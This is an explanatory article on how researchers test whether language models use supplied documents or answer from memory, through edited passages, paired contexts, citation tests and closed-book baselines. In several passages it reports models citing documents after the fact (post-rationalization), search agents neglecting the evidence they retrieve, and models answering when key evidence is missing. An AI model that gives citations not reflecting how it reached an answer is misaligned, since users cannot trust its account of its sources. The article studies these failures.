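# Why evaluations with agreeing context cannot show whether a model read it

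## What does it mean for a model to use what it was given?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. People often give the model material along with a question, such as a report, a page of search results, a photograph or a few worked examples. The answer may come from that material, as they expect, or from what the model learned in training. When the two agree, the answer looks the same either way. Researchers mostly study which source the model used by changing the material and asking the question again.

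In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a model "Who did US fight in world war 1?" twice. The first time, they gave it a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the model answered "Germany". The second time, they gave it the same passage with "Germany" replaced by "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany".

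The first answer is correct and matches the passage, so a grader would give it full credit and might well conclude that the model found the answer in the text. The second answer makes that conclusion hard to defend, because the passage now supports Taiwan and the model still gave the same answer.

Germany is still the true answer, and a well-read person given the edited passage might also say Germany and point out the error. The edit tests where the answer came from, not knowledge of history. Replacing a name with another of the same kind, which researchers call entity substitution, makes the passage and the model's prior knowledge support different answers, whereas both supported the same answer before the edit.

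### Two places an answer can come from

A model's answer can draw on two sources. The first is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can recall from its trained weights with no context supplied. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed once a model is in use, so the knowledge in them stops at some date. The second source is the context, which is everything that arrives with the question, such as a document, search results, worked examples or an image.

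Context agrees with a model when it supports the answer the model would have given without it, and conflicts when it supports a different answer. In the example, the Germany passage agrees with the model and the Taiwan passage conflicts with it.

In ordinary use, a document often supports the answer the model already prefers. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that this is often true even of questions about scientific papers. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a model receives a document stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin, answers Berlin, and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have recalled Berlin and then cited whichever passage matched, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer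 and citation are the same in both cases.

### One document, different models

Whether a document counts as agreeing or conflicting depends on what a particular model can recall, so the same document can agree with one model and conflict with another. This is clearest with facts that change over time. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A report of that final conflicts with what a model trained in 2025 can recall, but agrees with what a model learned if its training included the later news.

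Models of a similar age also differ in how much they can recall. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital, and separately measured what each model could recall without the false statement. Across six kinds of fact, recall in Pythia, a family of open research models, rose from 13% in the smallest model tested to 53% in the largest. A newer family, Ministral-3, reached 78%. When asked who wrote a book, the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not recall any of the answers. These models almost never answered with the true author when the prompt named a false one. That could be mistaken for close attention to the context, but they could not recall the true author even without the false statement.

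An edited document can agree with what a model already believes. If a model wrongly recalls Sydney as the capital of Australia, a passage edited to name Sydney agrees with the model, and the accurate passage, which names Canberra, conflicts with it. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, allow for this by sorting questions separately for each model. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly with no context and as unknown otherwise. They warn that an altered context for an unknown question may match something the model already believes.

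When a test must compare several models on the same items, this kind of sorting can leave only questions that every model already answers well. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document. Of 150 questions in psychology, economics and health, 86 passed this filter and an earlier screen for suitability. Users may well ask questions that some of these models answer less reliably.

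Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) were more lenient in *CUB*, a benchmark of techniques for improving how models use context. For one of their datasets, they chose facts that a single mid-sized model had memorised, then checked that the other models had each memorised at least 70% of them. For the model that had memorised the fewest, up to 30% of the documents meant to conflict with its memory may not have contradicted anything it could recall.

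### What "the model read it" can mean

Saying that a model read a document can mean that the text affected the model's internal processing, that the answer depended on the text, or that the model understood the text. There can be good evidence for one of these claims and none for the next.

An effect on processing is the easiest kind of use to establish, because a language model computes over all the text in its prompt, so different text almost automatically produces different internal states. But useful information can be present in those states and still not reach the answer. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models a list of 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. They also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the right pair's position in the list from the model's internal state. At some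 layer of the network, a probe could nearly always locate the pair, even when the model returned the wrong identifier or replied that the list contained no match.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that successfully extracting information from a model's internal state with a probe is no evidence that the model uses that information.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, watched something similar happen layer by layer. They asked three models which club a footballer plays for, after the player had moved. The prompt contained a line asserting the old club and also the player's current Wikipedia page, which names the new one. At each layer they converted the internal state into a score for each club. When the model qwen3-8b failed, the new club led in the earlier part of the upper layers and the old club overtook it in the final ones. In gemma-4-31b's failures the old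 club rose first and stayed ahead. Averaged over the upper third of the layers, the page still raised the score of the new club in all three models' failures. By the standard of internal processing, then, the page registered. The answer was the old club all the same. (Since the prompt itself asserted the old club, this was not a pure contest between memory and document.)

A model's answer depends on a text if the answer would have been different had the text been different. This is separate from whether the text supports the answer, a distinction made in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). The same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it, so a reader can check support by comparing the two texts, but checking dependence requires running the model again. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) base their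 method on the idea that if part of the context led to a statement, removing that part should substantially affect the response. Wallat and colleagues require both support and dependence of a faithful citation, meaning that the document must support the statement and must have had a causal effect on it.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a model used the document it cites, because it can produce identical text from memory, and that one has to look inside the model. This is correct about any single reply, but a pair of replies to two versions of a document is better evidence, because it shows whether the answer changes when the relevant fact does. It does not show how the model arrived at the new answer. Xu and colleagues likewise describe their own document edits as measuring behaviour without verifying internal reasoning.

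Understanding a passage requires much more than producing output that depends on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither the actor nor the film, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary. Citations moved this way for about one claim in seven on two of their sets of Wikipedia-based questions, one in eleven on a third, and one in thirty-five on questions drawn from the wider web. In each of these cases, the citation depended on the passage through a matching string of words.

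A passage can change a model's answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues, across six models, that in more than 60% of cases, placing a passage before a question made models abandon an answer they could otherwise give, whether or not the passage was relevant.

An unchanged answer after an edit is therefore easier to interpret than a changed one. *Search-G1* (2026), which trains search agents and tests them by replacing documents, treats an unchanged answer as evidence of weak dependence on the fact that changed. If the answer changes, the model may have reasoned from the new evidence, followed the surface of the text, or broken down because of the edit. If the model in the wartime example had answered Taiwan, that would have shown that its answer depended on the passage, but the model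 might only have copied the name that follows "declared war on". Most tests in this field address dependence, and a claim that a model "used" its context is safest when it means only that the answer depended on that context.

### Where the question arises, and why users should care

The most common setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. It is meant to supply information that the model lacks or holds in an outdated form. As *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) remarks, retrieval exists to remove the assumption that the model's knowledge matches the retrieved evidence. A test made up of well-known facts reintroduces that assumption.

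Search agents, which choose their own queries and read the results over many steps, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests several of them on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, and with four attempts allowed, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. With search available, more than half of the queries began from the model's own guesses. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older test, when every relevant document they could find was false.

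The material given to a model can also include examples or images. In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. If the examples are film reviews marked positive or negative, a model that already associates praise with "positive" can label the next review correctly even if the examples taught it nothing. An image is another source that can agree or disagree with the rest, and *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) treats conflicts between different pairs of sources as separate types. A model asked the color of a banana in a photograph may be able to answer "yellow" without the photograph.

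Ignoring a supplied document does the user no harm as long as the document and the model's memory are both correct. The harm comes when the facts change. If a model's answer does not depend on an agreeing document, replacing that document with a corrected or updated one will not change the answer, and the user will have no warning because every earlier answer was correct. Longpre and colleagues identify this failure to adapt as the more serious problem with ignoring retrieved documents.

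On August 8, 2026, Walters and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with web search on, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them, and answered that Chriss was chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. The answer may have come from the model's memory, the old article, or both.

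Other trials separate failing to open a page from failing to use it. When models had to find the right page among search results, gemma-4-31b endorsed a player's former club in 14 of 50 cases, and qwen3-8b did so in 16 of 49. With the page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b made no such errors, but qwen3-8b still made 8. Those 8 errors don't obviously come from recall, since qwen3-8b endorsed the former club in only 1 of 50 cases when it was given no evidence.

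Search is still worth having, since it raised claim-checking accuracy by 27 to 42 points for every model that Walters and colleagues tested under controlled conditions. Current models also don't generally ignore documents. When Luo and colleagues gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts all of them could recall, the models adopted the document's answer more often than not on most of the question sets. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answer most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Keeping the remembered answer was the better outcome because these documents were wrong, but it would have been worse if the documents had corrected the models' errors. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict, so readers of the rest could not tell that the document and the model's memory disagreed.

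## Why does a correct answer prove so little when the document agrees?

A correct answer is evidence that a model used a document only if it would have been less likely without the document. When the document agrees with what the model can recall, a correct answer is almost equally likely with or without it. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

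Suppose there are two models, with made-up success rates. The reader always takes its answer from the document and is right 95% of the time. The recaller ignores the document, answers from parametric knowledge and is right 90% of the time. A user who thinks they are equally likely to be using either model asks a question and gets a correct answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability that the model is the reader rises from 50% to just over 51%.

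Suppose someone edits the document to support a different answer. A model that reads the document gives the altered answer 95% of the time, and a model that answers from memory gives it 1% of the time, by accident. If the user sees the altered answer, the likelihood ratio is 95, and the probability that the model read the document rises from 50% to about 99%.

Asking more questions with agreeing documents adds evidence slowly. If the model is the reader, it takes roughly 270 such questions, on average, to gather as much evidence as that one altered answer provided, and this assumes the user knows both success rates. If the recaller were also right 95% of the time, no number of agreeing questions would distinguish the two.

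Test scores have the same ambiguity. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the context. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The context adds far more to the first system's score than to the second's, which the shared 0.60 does not show.

### One document per question

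Xu and colleagues prove a version of this argument that needs no assumed percentages. Their proof compares policies, meaning rules that turn an input into an answer. Take a set of questions in which each question appears with exactly one document, and let *f* be any policy that uses both. One can then build a second policy, *g*, that uses only the question:

1. For the first question, note the answer that *f* gives with its document, and make that *g*'s answer to the question.
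2. Do the same for every other question. Each question has only one document, so *g* never needs two different answers to the same question.
3. On this set, *g* now gives the same answer as *f* every time, including where *f* is wrong.

Any score based on those answers is therefore the same for both policies. Their answers can differ only if someone changes a document, which may change *f*'s answer but cannot change *g*'s.

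The proof also covers probabilities and written reasoning. *g* can copy the probabilities that *f* assigns to each answer. If it also copies *f*'s probabilities for each next word, it produces the same explanations. A larger set doesn't help if each question still has only one document, even with a million questions. Adding a second document for each question doesn't help either if *f* responds to both in the same way.

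### Two documents with different answers

An evaluation can test whether a model read the document by pairing two documents that support different answers to the same question. In the wartime example, one passage supports Germany and the other supports Taiwan. A question-only policy that always gives the same answer can be right about at most one passage, so its accuracy on the pair cannot exceed one half. With *K* documents supporting *K* different answers, the limit is 1/*K*.

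The limit also holds for policies that answer at random. Suppose a question-only policy gives the first answer with probability *p*₀ and the second with probability *p*₁. These add up to at most 1, so average accuracy, (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2, is at most one half. The chance of being right on both documents, *p*₀*p*₁, is at most one quarter.

Xu and colleagues state the result for random policies in terms of the loss used in training, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A question-only policy has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, on a balanced pair. A policy that gives 95% probability to whichever answer the document supports has a loss of about 0.05.

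A model with perfect recall that never uses the documents will score 50% on a set of such pairs, because it gets every original right and every altered version wrong. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the same model scores zero. This limit applies only to models that ignore the document completely, so a model that merely copied the name after "declared war on" could still get both passages right.

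### Separating memory from the document

Real models rarely answer only from the document or only from memory. Xu and colleagues use a simplified account in which an answer draws on both. The model's preference between two possible answers is the log-odds of the original one, which is zero when they are equally likely and positive when the original is more likely. Memory contributes *u* to the log-odds, and the document contributes *v* towards whichever answer it supports. The log-odds of the original answer are therefore *u* + *v* with the agreeing document and *u* − *v* with the altered one.

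The table gives three illustrative cases in which *u* + *v* is always 4.

| Source of the answer | *u* | *v* | Original answer, agreeing document | Original answer, altered document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Document only | 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The agreeing document gives the same result in all three cases because it determines only the sum, *u* + *v*. The altered document gives the difference, *u* − *v*, and we can solve for *u* and *v* from the two results. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first cancels *u*, the contribution of memory, and leaves 2*v*.

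The same algebra shows how training would affect the model's preference from memory. With *v* held at 2 and only agreeing documents in training, raising *u* from 0 to 2 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, so training encourages a stronger preference from memory. If training uses both documents in the pair equally, the same increase in *u* raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.36. For any fixed *v*, the loss on the pair is lowest when *u* is zero, a result that Xu and colleagues call prior cancellation. They also test the idea by training real models, as a later section describes.

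This statistical model assumes that both documents influence the answer equally strongly. But an edit might make a document less convincing, or leave in a sentence that still supports the original answer. There are then three unknowns (the strength of memory and the influence of each document) but only two measurements. If a language model keeps its original answer, its memory may be strong, or the altered document may be weak.

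### From training data to tests

These results are about what training data can teach, whereas most of this field is about tests. The first two also apply to tests. The construction of *g* uses only a list of questions, documents and answers, and a test set is such a list. So if a test has one document per question, some policy that never uses the documents can match any score on it. The limit of one half also holds for a test made of pairs. Prior cancellation does not apply, because a test doesn't change the model's weights, so paired documents in a test can reveal the influence of memory but cannot reduce it.

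A matching policy can exist even if a given model is unlikely to follow it. *g* may be just a lookup table with one entry per question, and a trained model can act like that table only if it already knows the answers. The model cannot already know the terms of an unpublished contract or the result of a match played after its training ended. A correct answer to such a question is strong evidence that the model used the document, unless the answer is easy to guess.

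The problem is therefore serious only where the model knows the answers, and it gets worse the more of them it knows. Suppose again that a model that reads the document is right 95% of the time. In Fouilhé and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the answers, so a correct answer from it is about 7 times as likely if it read the document as if it relied on memory. That ratio falls to 1.8 for the largest Pythia model, which recalled 53%, and to 1.2 for Ministral-3, which recalled 78%. The same test can lose most of its value as newer models know more.

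Results from altered documents are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues sorted questions about scientific papers by how strongly a small model, Qwen3-4B, preferred the original answer when it had no document. They measured the persistence rate, the share of initially correct answers that the model kept after the document was edited. The rate was 12% in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and 29% in the quarter with the strongest.

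### Probabilities and internal states

One objection is that a final answer is a crude measurement. An agreeing document can make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, and we can measure that change. In the mathematical model above, the log-odds are *u* without a document and *u* + *v* with an agreeing one, so the difference is *v*.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, make a related point. They observe that earlier measures mostly covered contexts chosen to contradict the model, although one may also want to measure contexts that reinforce what it already believes. Their persuasion score compares the model's probabilities for all possible answers with and without a context *c*. For a question *q*, it is

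Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)],

summed over the answers *a*. It is zero if the context changes nothing.

An agreeing document can still raise the probability of the correct answer, but the increase is small when the model is already confident. That is also when a correct answer is the weakest evidence that the model read the document. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If a document raises the probability of "Berlin" from 80% to 99%, the persuasion score is 0.18. If the model already gives Berlin 99%, an agreeing document can score at most 0.01, even if it removes all remaining doubt. From the same starting point, an altered document that moved 99% of the probability to the other answer would score 4.5. Small shifts are also hard to attribute to the relevant fact, since almost any added text changes the probabilities a little.

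A large score also does not guarantee that the model followed the context. Du and colleagues tested a Pythia model on 122 types of question, comparing contexts that led the model to give their stated answer with contexts that did not. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores for 59% of the types when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes-or-no questions.

Removing parts of the context has a similar limitation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each sentence by the effect of removing it. They warn that a sentence that supports the response can still get a low score if the model already knows the fact and doesn't rely on the context. They also expect problems when several sentences contain the same information, because deleting one leaves the others in place. Parametric knowledge has a similar effect to another copy of the sentence, except that editing the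 prompt can't remove it.

Another approach is to intervene inside the model. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave two older open models, Llama-2 and Phi-2, simple factual questions along with passages that stated the answers. They then blocked the connections that carry information from particular words to the point where the model produces its answer. Blocking the answer word in the passage lowered the answer's probability by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2, while blocking the subject of the question, which normally triggers recall, lowered it by less than 5%. They conclude that the models relied mainly on the context. This is evidence that models use a passage even when it agrees with what they already know, but most of the probability remained after either block, and the experiment doesn't settle where the rest came from.

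*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about three newer open models. When the context agreed with a model's parametric knowledge, the model's internal state reflected that knowledge more than the context. When the two conflicted, it reflected the context more.

Earlier work measured this balance along a single direction in the model's internal state. Islam and colleagues argue that one direction cannot separate the two contributions, just as *u* and *v* cannot be recovered from their sum alone, so they used two. As a check, they set the strength along each direction by hand. This reproduced the answers the models gave when told to follow one source or use both in 83% to 96% of cases.

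The two studies used different models and methods, so neither refutes the other. Islam and colleagues also compared largely different datasets, with most of the conflicts in one kind of question and most of the agreement in another, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference. But if they are right, altering a document also changes how the model treats it. A model could follow the altered document even if it had answered from memory when the original agreed with what it remembered. An altered answer shows that the model's answer can depend on the document. Concluding that it also did in the agreeing case requires assuming that the model works the same way in both cases.

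### Quotations and citations

Even an exact quotation does not show that a model based its answer on the document, because the model can choose its answer from memory and quote a matching sentence afterwards. A long exact quotation from an unpublished report does show that the model had access to the text, because it could hardly produce the wording by chance. A quotation from a well-known article is weaker evidence of access, since the model may have memorised it in training.

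If the model quotes the document before answering, it produces the answer from a prompt that includes the quotation, so the document can affect the answer indirectly. Tests can miss this effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the previous sentence, so their method may find no source for the age even though the document supplied the birth year. A fair test of a quoted answer therefore has to change the document and let the model generate the whole response again, including the quotation.

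Citations are weaker evidence than quotations, because a model can add a citation without reproducing any of the text. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a document to support it. Wallat and colleagues note that a citation added this way cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

Systems that write citations along with the answer have the same problem. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test described earlier, ran it on Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They planted words from the model's answer in a different document. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

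These percentages need careful interpretation. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control with no planted words. For documents that the model had already cited elsewhere, they first counted any citation of the document. The model cited it 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the words did not raise this rate. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. They also acknowledge a more charitable reading of the whole test, which is that once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

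Evidence from inside a model also supports this. van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", swapping the state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the model's citation. The citation seemed to depend on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

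They then multiplied the strength of the components that promote citation by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, so citing and answering are at least partly separate processes in this model. The experiment tested one small model, mostly on one-sentence documents, so larger systems may behave differently.

Training models to answer correctly does not appear to fix their citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents trained from it, all rewarded mainly for correct final answers. Every model received the same passages. None of the agents was measurably less likely than the base model to follow the planted words, and one was slightly more likely to on one of the four question sets. The study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points, and the agents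 could not run their own searches. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the reward is the same whether the model took its answer from the cited passage or added the citation afterwards.

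## Is it enough to take the document away?

The simplest way to check whether a model needs a document is to ask the same question without it. If the answer is still right, the model didn't need the document, but it may still have used the document when it was provided.

### Reading tests without the passages

Psychologists tested people without the document long before anyone tested language models that way. In studies published in 1990 and 1991, Katz and colleagues gave people multiple-choice reading questions from the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, without the passages. The test-takers still answered many questions correctly, and those who did well without the passages also tended to do well with them. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores depend substantially on factors that have little to do with understanding the passage.

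*The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply by Katz and colleagues, recounts how Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994. They tried to predict each question's difficulty from 46 features of the passage and 19 features of the question. The passage features mattered far more, sometimes explaining over half of the variation in difficulty. Both findings can be true, because people may be able to answer a question without its passage and still read the passage when they have it, so that a harder passage makes the question harder. The correlation between scores with and without the passage is also weak evidence that people skip the passage, since the same verbal skills probably help in both conditions.

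Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions without the passages to verbally able students at eight secondary schools, then asked about their strategies. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and answers. These strategies were also the most likely to succeed. So closed-book accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly with no context supplied, can reflect inference from the questions as well as recall.

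Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the same check to machine learning in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They trained models on versions of five popular reading tests with either the passages or the questions scrambled. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one of their models did slightly better without the story (56%) than with it (53%). On one of the twenty tasks in bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, a model reached 91% accuracy with the question alone and 93% with the question and the passage.

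Other tests were much harder without the real text. SQuAD asks for a stretch of words from a Wikipedia paragraph, and its F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 79% to 4% without the real paragraph. On a test built from CNN news stories, accuracy fell from 78% to 26%. That test replaces the names in the stories with anonymous markers, so models could not rely on what they had learned about particular people.

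Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every paper that introduces a reading test or claims progress on one report scores for models given only the question and for models given only the passage. They worried that researchers had an incentive to leave out unflattering results, because a paper introducing a dataset may be easier to publish without them.

Earlier models learned mainly from the training data for each test, so a high score without the passage pointed to a flaw in the test. Today's language models also use knowledge learned elsewhere, so evaluators have to measure closed-book accuracy again for each new model.

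### Four possible outcomes

Asking each question with and without the document gives four possible outcomes.

| | Right without the document | Wrong without the document |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the document** | The model did not need the document, but may have used it | The document probably made the difference |
| **Wrong with the document** | The document probably did harm | The model may have missed the answer, or the document may not contain it |

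The best evidence that a model used a document is an answer that is wrong without it and right with it. An answer that changes from right to wrong when the document is added also shows that the answer depended on it. If the answer is right both times, the test shows only that the document was unnecessary. If it is wrong both times, comparing the answers can still help, because two different wrong answers also suggest that the document had an effect.

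Filling in this table requires results for individual questions, because overall accuracy does not determine its entries. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents and 80 with them. The documents may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 20. The number of questions the model got right both times could be anywhere from 40 to 60.

### What raises or lowers closed-book accuracy

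Guessing raises a model's closed-book accuracy above the share of answers it has learned, especially when there are few possible answers. A model that has learned the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will score about 65%.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tries to separate guessing from recall. It introduces a test of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents and reports how often six models could answer from the question alone. They were right 9% to 15% of the time, averaging 11%. About 3 points of that average came from chance on questions with two possible answers, and the other 8 from facts the models had learned in training. The paper concludes that when a model scores above 80% with the documents, the additional 70 points or more represent genuine comprehension. This gain shows that the documents helped a lot, but a model can also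 gain points by copying words it does not understand.

Closed-book scores also depend on the number of attempts. The best one on BrowseComp, the 44.5% mentioned earlier, is the share of questions the model got right at least once in four attempts. If the model had the same chance of success on every question, a 14% chance per attempt would produce that score. Its accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be between about 14% and 44.5%, depending on how consistently it answers the same questions.

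Random variation between attempts can also make a document look useful. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whether or not it has the document, a quarter of the time it will be wrong without the document and right with it. The reverse will happen equally often, so the evidence that the document helped is how many more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong when it is added.

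Finally, a model that is allowed to abstain may do so on questions it could have answered. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, gave ten models 56 questions, mostly about Mexican financial regulation, with no documents. One prompt allowed the models to abstain and another told them always to answer. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for eight models, but the instruction to answer raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy by 12.5 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 10.7.

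These effects complicate an obvious remedy, discarding every question that a model can answer closed-book. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, that question has a 60% chance of passing a filter based on one attempt and a 13% chance of passing one based on four. If the model is allowed to abstain, more questions that it knows the answer to pass the filter.

Even a perfect filter would leave some of the model's behavior untested, because it removes every question the model can answer without the document. On the questions that remain, the model can do little but use the document. It may behave differently on the ones that were removed.

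### Search agents with the supporting pages removed

*LiveBrowseComp* applies these checks to search agents. Without tools, six recent models answered between 20% and 62% of the questions on four difficult tests, again with four attempts allowed. The models that scored highest without tools did not gain the most from searching. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from 20.4% and gained 49.4 points.

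In the next experiment, the agents kept their search tool, but the experimenters deleted every document that supported the correct answer. The experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with its own collection of documents, each labelled by how it relates to the question. The agents could find only irrelevant pages and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help.

| Model | No tools | Search with supporting pages removed |
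|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this impaired search than with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents form a guess from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so they struggle when they find no confirmation.

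The hard negatives could also explain the fall, because a page that nearly fits the question could lead an agent to drop a correct guess for a wrong one. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that this may happen. Repeating the experiment with only the irrelevant pages would show how much of the fall comes from the misleading pages and how much from the missing evidence.

The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check findings and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that searched, found no support and declined to answer would have followed its instructions and still scored zero. But agents that ran out of steps did get a prompt requiring a final answer, so caution probably isn't the whole explanation.

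Whatever the mix of causes, the result is hard to explain if agents ignore what they find. An agent that always answered from memory would have scored about the same in both conditions. MiniMax M2.5 instead went from right to wrong on at least 36.5% of the questions. Its answers depended heavily on the search results, even though nothing in them could help.

*LiveBrowseComp* also traces where search queries come from. It attributes a query to the model if the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to the search if it first appeared in a search result. The share attributed to the model was more than half overall and rose above 60% in later rounds. This suggests that memory guides much of the search, but the measure may overstate memory's role, because if an agent infers a new name by combining two retrieved clues, that name will first appear in its own reasoning.

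When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents mentioned it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This is more direct evidence of neglect than the origin of the queries, since a careful person might also propose an answer and then search to check it.

### Questions about recent facts

To remove the advantage of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Filters removed the best-known items from records of news events, films, games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, and the question writers started from the rest. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded any question for which they found some. They also discarded any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

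Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model, so the models could have given almost none of their correct answers without search. Accuracy with search ranged from 28% to 43% across eleven models, 14 to 36 points below each model's BrowseComp score. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions correctly without search, had the lowest accuracy with search.

People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp, in similar amounts of time, so most of the drop more likely comes from models being unable to answer from memory than from harder questions. However, the agents all used the same search service, and obscure new pages may be harder to find through it than older ones. The test will also become less useful as models train on later data, a problem that tests using invented facts avoid.

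### Removing only the key evidence

Taking away the whole document changes the task, because the model must then answer from memory. Evidence deletion removes only the passage that answers the question. The rest of the document stays, and the right response is to abstain.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a test with 3,344 pairs of complete and incomplete contexts. One pair concerns the year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The complete passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the incomplete one leaves out the place and the year. The instructions told models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

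A model can fail by answering when the evidence is missing (over-answering) or by abstaining when it is present (over-abstention). Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without extended reasoning. All but a few over-answered more than they over-abstained.

Two models can look far apart when complete and incomplete contexts are scored separately, even if their scores on pairs are similar. With complete contexts, Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode answered 81% of questions correctly, and Olmo-3-7B answered 38%. With incomplete contexts, Olmo-3-7B correctly abstained 88% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 43%. When a pair counted only if the model answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it, Qwen3.6-27B scored 34% and Olmo-3-7B scored 32%.

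PFaithBench also measures what Zhang and colleagues call internal knowledge leakage, the share of questions a model answers correctly even though the key evidence is missing. Model families averaged between 6% and 15%. Between 15% and 41% of the answers given without evidence were correct, so most over-answering produced errors.

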